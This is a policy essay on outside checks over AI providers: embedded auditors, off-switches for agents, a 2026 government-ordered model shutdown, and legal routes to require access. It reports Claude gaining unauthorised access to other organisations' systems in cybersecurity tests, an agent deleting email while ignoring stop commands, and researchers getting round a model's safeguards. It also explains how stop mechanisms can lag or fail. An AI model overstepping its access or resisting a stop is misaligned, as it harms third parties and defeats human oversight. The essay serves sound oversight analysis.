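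OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised "employee-like access" in September. Transluce says its own access is not comparable. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, objecting that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

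A narrow scope can be sensible for a first attempt, especially when visitors may see trade secrets or security weaknesses. The restriction on employees is harder to defend, because a worried engineer is unlikely to speak freely if the company has to know about the conversation first.

### What outside reviewers have found

METR's best-known criticism came just after Anthropic's announcement, but under older and weaker terms. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) had argued that misalignment, meaning a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend, was unlikely to cause catastrophic harm. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low but attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

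The three METR reviewers had read an internal version of the report. Examples missing from the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is good evidence that outsiders need to see more than a company publishes. It is weaker evidence of what outsiders would find if they could monitor the models themselves, because the reviewers worked only from a document that Anthropic had written. Anthropic could also have vetoed the review. To its credit, it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. But outsiders can't tell from one published review how a company would treat a more damaging one.

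A less publicised episode more strongly supports outside monitoring. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, but the scan missed some transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff discovered these in August while assembling material for METR, and that they revealed a fourth incident.

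Anthropic's staff, not METR, found the fourth incident, because they had to gather records for someone else. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other cases as serious.

METR had more access to the company for its next assessment. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff spent over eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews, and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) explains that Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that information had been redacted and whether its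 findings depended on that information.

Access to the private report again made a difference. Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". As Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. The public statement, though not false, sounded more certain than the company was.

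Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries about relying on evaluators' private judgment, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might escape human control. An AI evaluator has to exercise much more judgment than an accountant, who can check a company's books against established rules. Other experts can't properly challenge the evaluator's judgment without seeing the evidence.

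### When access is a favour

Under the 1947 ruling, a telephone customer who met the conditions could record calls even if Bell objected. METR, Apollo and Transluce have no such right. Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners who work inside banks, but a bank can't dismiss its examiners. Gyges (2026) concludes in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not, partly because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Gyges also cites METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies.

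METR does have some independence. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that it accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although companies supply access and free use of their models. But an unpaid evaluator can still want to be invited back. Transluce hopes to follow its six-week pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, and OpenAI will decide what Transluce can see. That gives Transluce a reason to choose its arguments carefully, even if its staff are honest.

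Other people can't rely on the favour either. In November 2026 a UK House of Commons committee asked Anthropic about the redactions in METR's assessment. Pip White, who heads Anthropic's UK and Ireland business, replied on December 4 that the company could not give the committee the unredacted report. White (2026) argued that the redacted information was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster, but acknowledged that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

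The argument has some force, since publishing ways to speed up AI research could increase the danger that METR was investigating. But a parliamentary committee can take evidence in private, so the risk of publishing does not by itself justify refusing to let anyone else check.

An auditor who has to accept access as a favour should at least negotiate the terms before starting. Most of these already appear in one of the agreements with OpenAI:

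- The auditor can publish a list of what it asked to see and what the company refused, as Transluce will.
- It can explain how redactions affected its conclusions, as Apollo and Transluce can.
- Someone outside the company's management receives the full report. Transluce's will go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear disputes about access.
- If the company ends the access early, it gives written reasons that the auditor may publish.

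The last term would make an auditor's sudden departure harder to hide, though a company could still send the auditor away. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic plans to propose by December 15, 2026, how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

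## Attach an off-switch

A monitor could show the hotel that a refund had gone to the wrong card, but the hotel would need an off-switch to stop the agent from making the same mistake with the next guest.

People use "off-switch" for three different things: ending one's own session, stopping an organisation's agents, and shutting down a service for everyone. A provider has little reason to stop customers from ending their own sessions, but strong reason to refuse them the power to shut down the service for everyone.

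| What the switch stops | Who could hold it | Who else it affects |
|---|---|---|
| One person's session or task | The user, or a parent in the case of a young child | Usually nobody, unless someone is waiting for the result |
| Some or all of an organisation's agents | An administrator appointed by the organisation | Staff, customers and suppliers who depend on the agents |
| A model or service for everyone | The provider, or a government with legal power over it | Every customer, and the people who rely on those customers |

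An organisation's switch should have its own key that can only stop tasks. Someone who stole the key could interrupt the organisation's work, but couldn't use it to read clients' emails or send money.

### How a stop works outside the model

Telling an agent to stop doesn't always work. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, reported that her OpenClaw agent was deleting her email and ignoring her commands to stop. She had to run to the computer that hosted it, "like I was defusing a bomb", according to Goldman (2026). The agent had worked well for weeks on a test inbox. On her real inbox, its harness shortened the conversation to save space, and the agent lost her instruction to ask before acting, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026).

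An off-switch should therefore act on something the model doesn't control. There are four main choices.

| Method | What it stops | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel the request | The answer that the model is producing | Actions the agent has already taken and, with some providers, the model's work on the answer |
| Withdraw credentials | The agent's access to email, files or payments | Access that the agent already has, until it expires |
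| Block network access | Traffic to and from the agent's computer | Work already under way on the provider's computers |
| Halt the harness | New requests and new actions | Requests already sent, and any separate programs that the agent started |

With OpenAI's API, closing the connection ends an ordinary request, but a background request keeps running until the customer's software sends a separate command to cancel it. A batch, a large set of requests submitted together, can take up to ten minutes to stop and may leave partial results, according to OpenAI's *Cancel batch*.

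Providers also differ in whether they stop work when a customer cuts off an answer as it arrives. According to a list kept by OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, OpenAI and Anthropic stop immediately, while Google, Mistral and Amazon's Bedrock finish the answer and the customer pays for all of it.

Even a confirmed cancellation may not be final. Jha (2025), a developer, cancelled a long background job within a second of starting it. The system listed the job as cancelled, but a few minutes later listed it as completed and returned the full answer. This is one person's report, and the fault may be gone by now, but anyone who depends on a cancel command can easily test it on a long, harmless job.

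An unwanted answer that nobody reads wastes money but does little other harm. An agent that can still act is more dangerous, so it's usually more important to halt the harness and withdraw the agent's credentials than to stop the answer.

### Why an agent may have another hour

An agent often reaches email or files with an access token, a temporary pass that it sends to the service. Microsoft's access tokens last an hour by default. When one expires, the agent's software requests another, and Microsoft checks whether the agent should still have access. If the email service doesn't check before then, the agent may keep sending email for up to an hour after an administrator withdraws its access.

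Suppose a wine wholesaler's agent gets a new 60-minute token at 2:00 p.m. At 2:05 the office manager sees that it is offering customers last year's prices, and she withdraws its access. The agent can still send email until the token expires at 3:00, which at four emails a minute means 220 more wrong offers. If she also halts the harness at 2:05, the agent stops almost immediately.

Some services can recheck a token before it expires. Microsoft says the recheck usually takes effect almost at once but can take up to 15 minutes, which would limit the wholesaler's agent to about 60 more emails. A rule that blocks certain network locations works instantly. Microsoft tried shorter-lived tokens, but these made its services less reliable without removing the risk. Tokens that services recheck can last up to 28 hours, so one could stay usable that long if the recheck fails.

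Rechecking does not cover everything. Many web applications issue their own session tokens, which Microsoft can't cancel centrally, so the administrator may have to end those sessions in each application. Software accounts, which many agents use, have also been slower to cut off. Microsoft can now cut off some of them within minutes instead of the usual 60 to 90, according to Collab365's *Risky Entra apps can lose access tokens within minutes* (2026).

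Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* explains how an organisation can disable one agent or put a temporary hold on all of them. The hold refuses new tokens, so an agent with a valid token may keep running for a while. The hold may also miss older agents that Microsoft's system registered as ordinary applications. Microsoft warns that running agents may fail and that help desks may get more calls, and it recommends a trial that records what the hold would have blocked. An organisation should run this trial before it has an emergency.

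Reversing a stop takes time too. If an administrator disables an account by mistake and restores it straight away, Microsoft's email service typically takes another 35 to 40 minutes to recognise the account.

### What a stop leaves half done

A stop can interrupt a task at a bad moment. Suppose a charity's agent is paying volunteers' expenses when the treasurer notices a problem and stops the agent after it has sent a payment but before recording it. If the agent later restarts from its own record, it will pay that volunteer twice. The charity can prevent this by giving each claim a unique reference number and having the bank reject any payment that reuses a number.

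It also helps to have two buttons. One lets the agent finish and record its current step before it stops, which would have been better for the charity. The other stops it immediately, which is better if the agent is deleting files.

The provider can help by publishing what each cancel command stops, how long it takes, and what continues afterwards. The provider can't undo a payment a bank has already made.

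### The telephone rule for cutting someone off

Telephone companies had their own off-switch, since they could disconnect a customer. The old tariff let Bell do this even for a harmless attachment. Part 68 lets a company cut off service only if a device is harming the network or the company reasonably decides that harm is imminent.

Section 68.108, in eCFR's current text, sets out what the company must do:

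1. Where practicable, it warns the customer that it may have to interrupt service. If it can't give a warning, it may act immediately, as long as that is reasonable in the circumstances.
2. It makes the interruption temporary and promptly tells the customer about it.
3. It gives the customer a chance to correct the problem.
4. It tells the customer about the right to complain to the FCC.

AI providers' recent suspensions have often been closer to the old tariff. Anthropic and Google gave no notice when they cut off outside harnesses in early 2026. A provider may have to act at once if a harness is overloading its service, but that doesn't justify denying the customer a prompt explanation and a chance to disconnect the harness. A suspended customer also has no equivalent of the FCC to complain to.

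Section 68.108 would also work for a faulty outside control, with one addition. Suppose a firm's off-switch malfunctions and sends the provider 50 cancel commands a second. The provider can reasonably block it, but the firm's agent would then run without the switch the firm relies on. The provider should pause the agent as well, or warn the firm first if there is time.

### Laws on stopping AI

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to choose job applicants, to have an off-switch. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge must be able to intervene or to halt the system "in a safe state" with a "stop" button or something similar. For the charity's agent, a safe state would mean that it had recorded every payment it had sent.

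A 2026 amendment postponed these duties until December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act lists, which include recruitment, exam marking and credit scoring. It postponed them until August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as lifts and medical devices.

Article 14 gives a switch to the organisation that uses the system. It doesn't oblige a provider to accept a switch that somebody else made, and it doesn't cover an ordinary chatbot that helps with recipes. A hospital or employer could still use the article to insist on a working switch before buying a high-risk system.

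In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to be able to shut them down completely and to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. The governor vetoed it. The state's 2025 law on advanced models, SB 53, requires developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents but does not require an off-switch.

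### The shutdown of June 2026

The US government has already caused a provider to switch off a model for everyone. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Both were the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos went to a small group of organisations for defensive cybersecurity.

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on June 12, Anthropic received a Commerce Department order to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. The order did not mention American users. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published by Anthropic, explains that the company disabled both models for all customers because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Its other models stayed available.

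Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, show how to exploit one. The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious this was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the government had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic called the finding narrow and complained that the order gave no specific details of the government's concern. Anthropic later reported that every other model it tested, including its less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

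The legal basis was uncertain. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice that a company needs a licence for a particular export. The letter cited a regulation on military intelligence uses in certain countries, including Russia and China, and a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this authority covered people who used the models online, because they never received the weights or the code. Commerce could answer that a foreign company might copy a model's abilities by collecting its answers. Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on June 23.

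Commerce let Anthropic restore Mythos to a limited group on June 26. The group had more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026), *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and access to Fable returned on July 1. By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. The filter also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary coding.

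### When stopping does the harm

The strongest argument against an outside switch is that it can hurt people who rely on the service, and the June shutdown gives some evidence of this. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) called it "deeply jarring" for developers and other early users. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned companies that had built the models into their own products to expect interruptions. These companies could switch to another model, but might first have to test it and check what they had promised their customers.

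Blockchain Commons, which wants people to run models on their own computers, nevertheless called the immediate disruption minor, because the models were only days old and Anthropic's other models still worked. Both views are plausible. The same order would probably have done much more damage two years later, when more businesses depended on Fable.

When a switch stops only the customer's own agents, this is a reason to design the switch carefully, not to refuse it. The customer can already stop using the service by cancelling the account, so the switch mostly makes stopping quicker. The provider can suggest that the customer arrange a backup.

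Sometimes a filter is better than an off-switch. Suppose a pharmacy's agent answers 40 callers an hour, and the pharmacist discovers that it gives wrong advice about one blood thinner. Turning it off for three hours would leave 120 callers without answers. If only two of them had questions about that drug, the pharmacy could send those two calls to a person and let the agent answer the other 118. If the pharmacist doesn't know which other answers are wrong, she should turn the agent off.

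The objection is much stronger against a switch that turns the service off for everyone, because one mistake affects people who had no say in the decision. No customer, parent or auditor should hold that switch. A government may sometimes need it, and Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe models under a fair and open legal process. Rozenshtein wants Congress to create such a process, with clear standards.

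Section 68.108 would be a reasonable starting point. The government would give the provider its evidence, allow time for a repair unless the danger was immediate, and set a date for reviewing the order. Customers should also get notice where possible, since they may need to move their work elsewhere. In June customers got almost no notice, although Sacks's account suggests that Anthropic had some warning.

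The order's breadth is harder to fix. Anthropic could have kept the models running for Americans if it had known every user's nationality, but then hundreds of millions of people might have had to prove their nationality before using a chatbot. An order aimed at a dangerous use, such as writing code for cyberattacks, would not need those checks if the company's filters could recognise that use reliably.

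## Find a legal power to require access

If a provider still refuses a harmless control, the person who wants to attach it needs a law that can override the refusal. Telephone customers had a federal statute that required Bell, as a common carrier, to offer reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. The FCC could enforce the statute nationwide, but that power was in doubt until 1976 because states also regulated telephone companies and some wanted to keep customers' equipment off the network.

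### How North Carolina lost

After the Carterfone ruling, the North Carolina Utilities Commission proposed to ban customers' own equipment from any line that carried calls within the state. Nebraska's attorney general advised that FCC rulings did not control such lines, and that a motel needed the state's approval before connecting its own internal communications equipment.

Equipment makers asked the FCC to declare that states could not do this, and in 1974 it did. AT&T, several other telephone companies and the state regulators' national association joined North Carolina in challenging the declaration. In *North Carolina Utilities Commission v. Federal Communications Commission* (1976), the Fourth Circuit sided with the FCC by two votes to one.

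The states had a reasonable argument, since the Communications Act denies the FCC power over telephone service within a state. But people used the same telephone and wire for local and interstate calls. North Carolina's rule exempted equipment on separate lines that carried only interstate calls, but no company offered ordinary long-distance service that way. The Fourth Circuit held that a state could not use its power over local calls to cancel what the FCC had allowed for interstate ones. The dissenting judge thought Congress had written another section of the Act to protect the states' control.

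In 1977 the same court rejected a challenge to the registration programme itself. If the states had won, a company selling answering machines might have had to bring a case like Carterfone in every state that kept a ban.

An AI user has none of these supports. Providers are not common carriers, no US statute requires their terms to be reasonable, and no agency reviews their refusals. A state could act first, as California did with its 2018 net neutrality law, which requires broadband companies to treat internet traffic equally. Ramzanali and Rajan suggest that states might do something similar for AI models. That would reverse the roles of the 1970s, because a state would be requiring access that the federal government had not. It could also lead to conflicting rules again. For example, one state might require providers to send pupils' conversations to a school's filter, while another prohibited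 sending them to any outside company.

### Opening an interface or leaving users alone

To comply with the Hush-A-Phone order, Bell only had to stop threatening people, because the cup already fitted the telephone. Part 68 requires more, because telephone companies must supply technical information that equipment makers need.

AI controls differ in the same way. A browser extension only needs the provider not to interfere with it or its user, but a filter inside the provider's phone app may need the provider to build an interface.

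A rule that only bars the provider from interfering with users is easier to justify than one that requires an interface, because an interface takes engineers' time and may give attackers a new way in. The table shows what each possible source of law could do, except the child-safety bills.

| Source of law | Could it make a provider open an interface? | Could it stop a provider from punishing users who attach something themselves? |
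|---|---|---|
| US computer-access law | No | Only in part, by limiting hacking claims |
| EU Digital Markets Act | Yes, for the largest platforms, but the 2026 decisions cover Android and not AI models | The 2026 decisions do not deal with this |
| US antitrust law | Possibly, at the end of a lawsuit | Possibly, at the end of a lawsuit |
| Proposed US neutrality duty | Only if the provider already opens it to its own products or to similar customers | Only if the provider treats similar customers differently |

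### Amazon v. Perplexity

The most important recent case on attaching software without permission is Amazon's November 2025 lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity. Perplexity makes a browser called Comet with an assistant that can shop on Amazon for its user. Amazon accused Perplexity of computer fraud because the assistant did not identify itself and Perplexity would not stop when asked. Amazon corresponds to an AI provider that objects to an outside control, and Perplexity to the control's maker.

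In March 2026 a district court barred Perplexity's shopping assistant from customers' Amazon accounts, even though the customers had given it permission. The Ninth Circuit paused that order the following week, before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026). The appeals court set the order aside on August 4.

The decision depended on how the assistant worked. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the assistant takes screenshots of the browser on the customer's computer and sends them to Perplexity, whose servers send back instructions for using the site. The customer's computer carries out those instructions. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly.

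The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act applies to "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation. The judges read "whoever" to mean a person and considered the assistant a tool, so they concluded that the customer had accessed Amazon's computers. They distinguished the 2016 ruling against a company that got round Facebook's block, because that company's own systems had sent messages on Facebook. They also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make its customers criminals. They found Amazon's evidence of harm weak, since it was largely a claim that the assistant might not choose the best product or price.

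On September 10, the Ninth Circuit refused to reconsider its rejection of Amazon's bid to block Perplexity, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). But the ruling covers only the likely outcome, on the evidence so far, of claims under the federal hacking law and a similar California law. According to McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), the judges said they were not creating new rules for AI agents. They also noted that Amazon could still control its customers' access through its terms of service.

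Amazon has since turned to those terms. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on September 21 Amazon filed an amended complaint that relied on contract law and accused Perplexity of misleading the Ninth Circuit. The evening before, Amazon had begun blocking Meta's assistant Muse and showing Muse's users a notice that unauthorised agents breached Amazon's conditions. Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had said at launch that Muse could not see people's passwords.

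A man recovering from a gambling problem might install a browser extension that hides betting odds in a chatbot's answers. The extension runs on his laptop and reads only what his browser has already received. On the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, only he has accessed the provider's computers, not the extension's maker. If the maker's own servers logged in to his account and collected the answers for him, the maker would face greater legal risk, and he would probably have broken the provider's rule against sharing login details.

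Even the first version has limited protection. The provider may not be able to sue the maker for hacking, but it can redesign its page so the extension stops working, or close the man's account if its terms allow. He could also face a claim. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law and published McCarthy's article on his blog, asks what users' legal position is if the company behind their software is not responsible.

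### Whose errand the software is running

The computer's location is an awkward test because many AI agents now run on their maker's servers. In a Harvard commentary, *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, Zefang Wu (2026) proposes asking whom the agent is acting for. If an agent follows its user's instructions, courts would presume that the company behind it has inherited the user's permission. The platform could rebut that presumption by showing that the company used a particular visit for its own purposes.

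Wu takes the idea from the law of agency, under which a person sent on an errand has authority to do what the errand requires and no more. He also relies on a 2018 Ninth Circuit ruling about Rimini, a company that provided technical support to users of Oracle's software. Rimini used automated tools, which Oracle's terms prohibited, to download support materials for those customers. The court held that this did not violate California's computer-access law, because the customers were entitled to the materials.

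This argument would help controls that can't run on the user's device. The gambling filter's maker could collect answers through its own servers, as long as it used them only to filter. If it also used the man's conversations to train a chatbot, it would be pursuing its own business and could lose the protection.

One difficulty is that the provider doesn't know what the user asked the software to do. Wu replies that the provider can examine the requests that reach its servers and get other evidence through a lawsuit. But a filter maker with four employees could win the lawsuit and still go bankrupt. It could reduce this risk by publishing what its software does with each conversation and keeping technical records that show this.

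Wu accepts that platforms may still block automated traffic and close accounts. He notes that nothing in the record suggests Amazon has closed any customer's account for using Perplexity's assistant, perhaps because those customers spend money there. An AI provider may be less reluctant to lose a subscriber who pays $20 a month and uses $50 worth of computing.

### The European order to open Android

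The European Union's Digital Markets Act goes further, because it can require the largest digital platforms to open their systems to others. On July 16, 2026, the European Commission ordered Google to open Android, its phone operating system, to competing AI assistants. The order covers 11 Android features (Sweezy, 2026, *EU Orders Google To Open Android To ChatGPT And Other AI Rivals*). Users will be able to start their chosen assistant by voice and have it carry out tasks in other apps (Siddiqui, 2026, *Rival AI assistants could soon gain full access to Android features*). Google must give rival assistants the same access as its own assistant, Gemini, by July 2027 (Telecompaper, *Google given a year to open up Android to other AI assistants*).

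Google objects that giving outside apps such deep access to a phone bypasses its safety protections. The objection is serious, since an assistant that can act in other apps might send messages or spend money. But Gemini has the same powers, so Google would have to show why it can't make outside assistants meet the standards it sets for Gemini.

In this case ChatGPT is the attachment and Android is the network, so the order would not make OpenAI accept an outside filter on ChatGPT. A family could benefit indirectly by choosing an assistant with a strict built-in filter and using it by voice as easily as Gemini. Someone who wants to attach a filter to ChatGPT itself would need the Commission to impose a similar duty on the AI service.

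### Antitrust law

In the United States, a company harmed by a provider's refusal could bring an antitrust suit, as could a state attorney general or the federal government. A court that found a violation could order the provider to treat its customers equally. Ramzanali and Rajan think such suits would be slow and expensive, and that each provider would require a separate case.

The telephone cases support them. Litton eventually won a large judgment against AT&T, but Phonetele sued over its call blocker in 1974 and finally lost in 1989, a longer wait than most makers of AI filters could manage.

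Antitrust law also deals with harm to competition. A company that sells a monitor might have a case if a provider blocked that monitor to sell its own. A mother who wrote a filter for her son probably would not, because she is not competing with anyone and may struggle to show that blocking one homemade program affected a market.

The Federal Trade Commission could instead write a general rule under its power over unfair methods of competition. It would then not have to sue each provider separately, but Ramzanali and Rajan expect that companies would challenge the rule in court. They also mention a voluntary agreement among providers, but doubt that companies would limit themselves without government pressure.

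### A neutrality duty, and the Windsurf case

Ramzanali and Rajan prefer an act of Congress and offer a draft. It would prohibit a provider from discriminating unreasonably among "similarly situated customers" in price, speed, reliability or access to models, and it would treat the provider's own products as customers. It would also ban fees for switching to another model and stop providers from using private information about a customer's app to compete with it. Providers would have to publish their prices and their policies on refusing service.

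Their main example is Windsurf, the coding assistant that lost access to some Claude models in June 2025. By that April, Windsurf had annual revenue of about $100 million, and OpenAI was in talks to buy it for $3 billion. Anthropic said it wanted to save its computing capacity for lasting partnerships, and its co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Anthropic also sold its own coding assistant, Claude Code, which gave it a second reason to weaken Windsurf. Some frustrated users left for competitors. OpenAI never completed the purchase. Google hired Windsurf's chief executive and other leaders, and Cognition bought the rest of the company.

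Ramzanali and Rajan believe their rule would have stopped Anthropic, but Anthropic could have argued that a company about to join its main competitor was not "similarly situated" to other customers. A court might have rejected this argument because the sale had not happened, but Windsurf needed an answer in five days.

The draft's security exception also needs to be fixed. It seems intended to let providers respond to fraud and security incidents, but it appears in a list of things the law would not *require* providers to do. Read literally, it excuses a provider from protecting against an attack but leaves open whether the provider may cut off an attacker.

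The proposal is mainly for businesses that build products on AI models, and it would help only some people who want to attach a control. A school that buys API access is clearly a customer. If the provider slowed the school's requests because they passed through an outside filter, but served similar schools normally, the school would have a good complaint. It is less clear whether someone with a ChatGPT subscription counts as a customer of the model, because Ramzanali and Rajan describe the duty as applying to companies that offer an API.

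A bigger gap is that the draft would let a provider block every outside filter, as long as it treated all customers equally. The draft copies section 202(a) of the Communications Act, which forbids discrimination, but has no equivalent of section 201(b), which requires a carrier's rules to be reasonable. The FCC used both sections against the Carterfone ban. Congress could also prohibit providers from unreasonably restricting a control that harms no one except its user. That would protect the man with the gambling filter without requiring the provider to build anything for him.

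The draft might also open some interfaces. If a provider's own app for parents receives an alert when a child seems distressed, the maker of an outside app that uses the same model could ask for the same alerts. But a provider with no such app would not have to create alerts.

### If the user can go elsewhere

A provider can object that a legal power to require access is unnecessary. Telephone customers needed the FCC because they had only one company to choose from, and the government already regulated that company's profits. An AI customer who dislikes a provider's rule can use another provider, or run an open-weight model and attach any filter to it. If enough parents want outside filters, some company will allow them to win their business.

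There is good evidence for this. OpenAI welcomed outside harnesses soon after Anthropic blocked them. OpenAI's share of business spending on model APIs fell from half at the end of 2023 to 27 percent by 2025, so many customers had evidently switched or bought their new services elsewhere. Windsurf survived partly because it already offered models from several companies.

A few companies still have most of the market. In the 2025 estimate that Ramzanali and Rajan cite, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together had 88 percent of spending on model APIs, and Meta had another 8 percent. US antitrust agencies measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share and adding the results. These four shares give a total of about 2,830, and the agencies' 2023 guidelines treat a market as highly concentrated above 1,800. The market is still much less concentrated than local telephone service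 was, since a town with one telephone company would score 10,000. The figures also leave out consumers' subscriptions, so they are weak evidence about a parent's choices.

Ramzanali and Rajan argue that a temporary lead can do lasting damage. A company might have the best coding model for only eight months, but that is long enough to ruin a startup that depends on it.

Changing providers also takes work. Suppose a housing charity uses a model to draft 80 kinds of letter and has checked that each one states tenants' rights correctly. If rechecking takes 30 minutes per letter, changing models takes 40 hours. The charity might reasonably do that once to get a much better service, but not every time a provider changes its rules on filters.

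A choice of providers doesn't always help. A mother can cancel one chatbot and pay for another, but her 14-year-old may keep using a free account with the first. Switching is also pointless if all the providers have similar rules. OpenAI's and Anthropic's consumer terms, for example, both restrict automated access and forbid shared logins.

A university with its own computers and technical staff can solve the problem by running an open-weight model, so such a university has a fairly weak case for forcing a provider to open an interface. A family with one old laptop has a stronger case, because even if it paid another company to run the model, it would need that company's permission for some kinds of filter.

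The law has sometimes required businesses that were not monopolies to serve people fairly. Ramzanali and Rajan note that English courts applied such a duty to inns by the fourteenth century, although a traveller refused at one inn could sometimes find another. The FCC has applied attachment rules to part of the mobile telephone market, where customers could choose between companies.

The point about regulated profits is harder to answer. A regulator that makes a telephone company spend money on connections can account for the cost when it sets the company's rates. AI providers have no such arrangement, and Ramzanali and Rajan report that OpenAI and Anthropic were losing billions of dollars a year. Suppose an interface cost $2 million a year to run and 50,000 families used it. Covering the cost would mean charging each of those families $40 a year, or each of ten million subscribers 20 cents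 a year.

Competition therefore weakens the case for requiring providers to build interfaces more than the case for banning them from punishing users over harmless attachments. Congress could apply the ban to every provider, since even a small one can comply by doing nothing. It could limit the duty to build interfaces to the largest providers and let them recover the cost, so that a new company with 12 employees would not have to build an interface nobody had requested.

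## Write an attachment standard for AI services

If providers decide each request from scratch, they have to repeat the work for each new school or employer, and two providers may reach opposite answers. With a published standard, the maker of a control could learn the requirements before building it. A legislature could give the standard legal force, or providers could adopt it voluntarily and write it into their terms.

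Part 68 is a good starting point because it already divides the problem into parts. The table's telephone column follows the current text in the eCFR. "Workable" means providers could adopt the AI rule now. "Doubtful" means nobody has a reliable way to apply part of the rule, and "missing" means the rule depends on a duty or an institution that AI services don't have.

| Part | Telephone rule | Draft rule for AI | Rating |
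|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | In a house, usually within 30 cm of where the wire enters | The customer's side includes its devices, its network and the software it runs; the provider's side starts at the provider's servers | Workable, except inside a provider's phone app, where the provider's software runs on the customer's device |
| Harm | Four harms to the company's staff, equipment and billing, and to other people's service | Access to the provider's systems or other accounts without permission; wrong bills; worse service for other customers; preventing the provider from meeting a specific legal duty | Doubtful, because some harm depends on what a message says |
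| Technical limits | Published after 30 days' public notice; they may cover only the four harms | Published limits on requests per minute, repeated requests, and the storage of keys and records | Workable, because testers can count or inspect all of these |
| Testing | Normally one sample of each type | A laboratory tests how the control connects, and automatic tests cover later updates | Doubtful, because a control that contains a model may not behave as it did in the test |
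| Responsible party | Usually the certificate holder, manufacturer or importer | The control's maker, or whoever modifies it | Workable, because the control can send its maker's name and version when it connects |
| Notice of changes | The company supplies interface information on request | 30 days' notice of planned changes, with a test version; urgent security repairs are exempt | Missing, because no general rule requires it |
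| Complaints | The FCC | An independent reviewer who can order a connection | Missing, because most customers have only the provider's support team and then arbitration |

Part 68 also has a useful rule for unanswered requests. The owner of an apartment building can ask the telephone company where the company's side of the wiring ends. If the company doesn't answer within ten business days, the owner may assume that its side ends where the wiring enters the property. An AI standard could likewise let a control connect if the provider doesn't answer a request within ten business days. The provider could still disconnect the control later if it caused harm.

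### Where the telephone comparison is weakest

An engineer can measure the voltage an answering machine puts on a line, and the result doesn't depend on what the callers say. But a limit on traffic can't distinguish an AI filter that removes swear words from one that removes warnings about dangerous drug combinations, because both may send the same number of requests in the same format.

The draft avoids much of this problem by covering only controls. A program that rewrites requests to get past a provider's safeguards is not a control, so the provider could refuse it.

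Some restrictions can still hurt people who never chose the service. Suppose a landlord uses an AI agent to answer tenants' emails and adds a filter that deletes any mention of their right to repairs. The filter creates no extra load, but the tenants lose information they need. Part 68 would not help them, because it protects other people's telephone service, not their interests in general.

The provider can ask whether it would let the landlord give the agent the same instruction in words. If its usage rules forbid the instruction, they should forbid the filter too. If the rules allow the instruction, the filter makes little difference, and the tenants have to rely on housing law.

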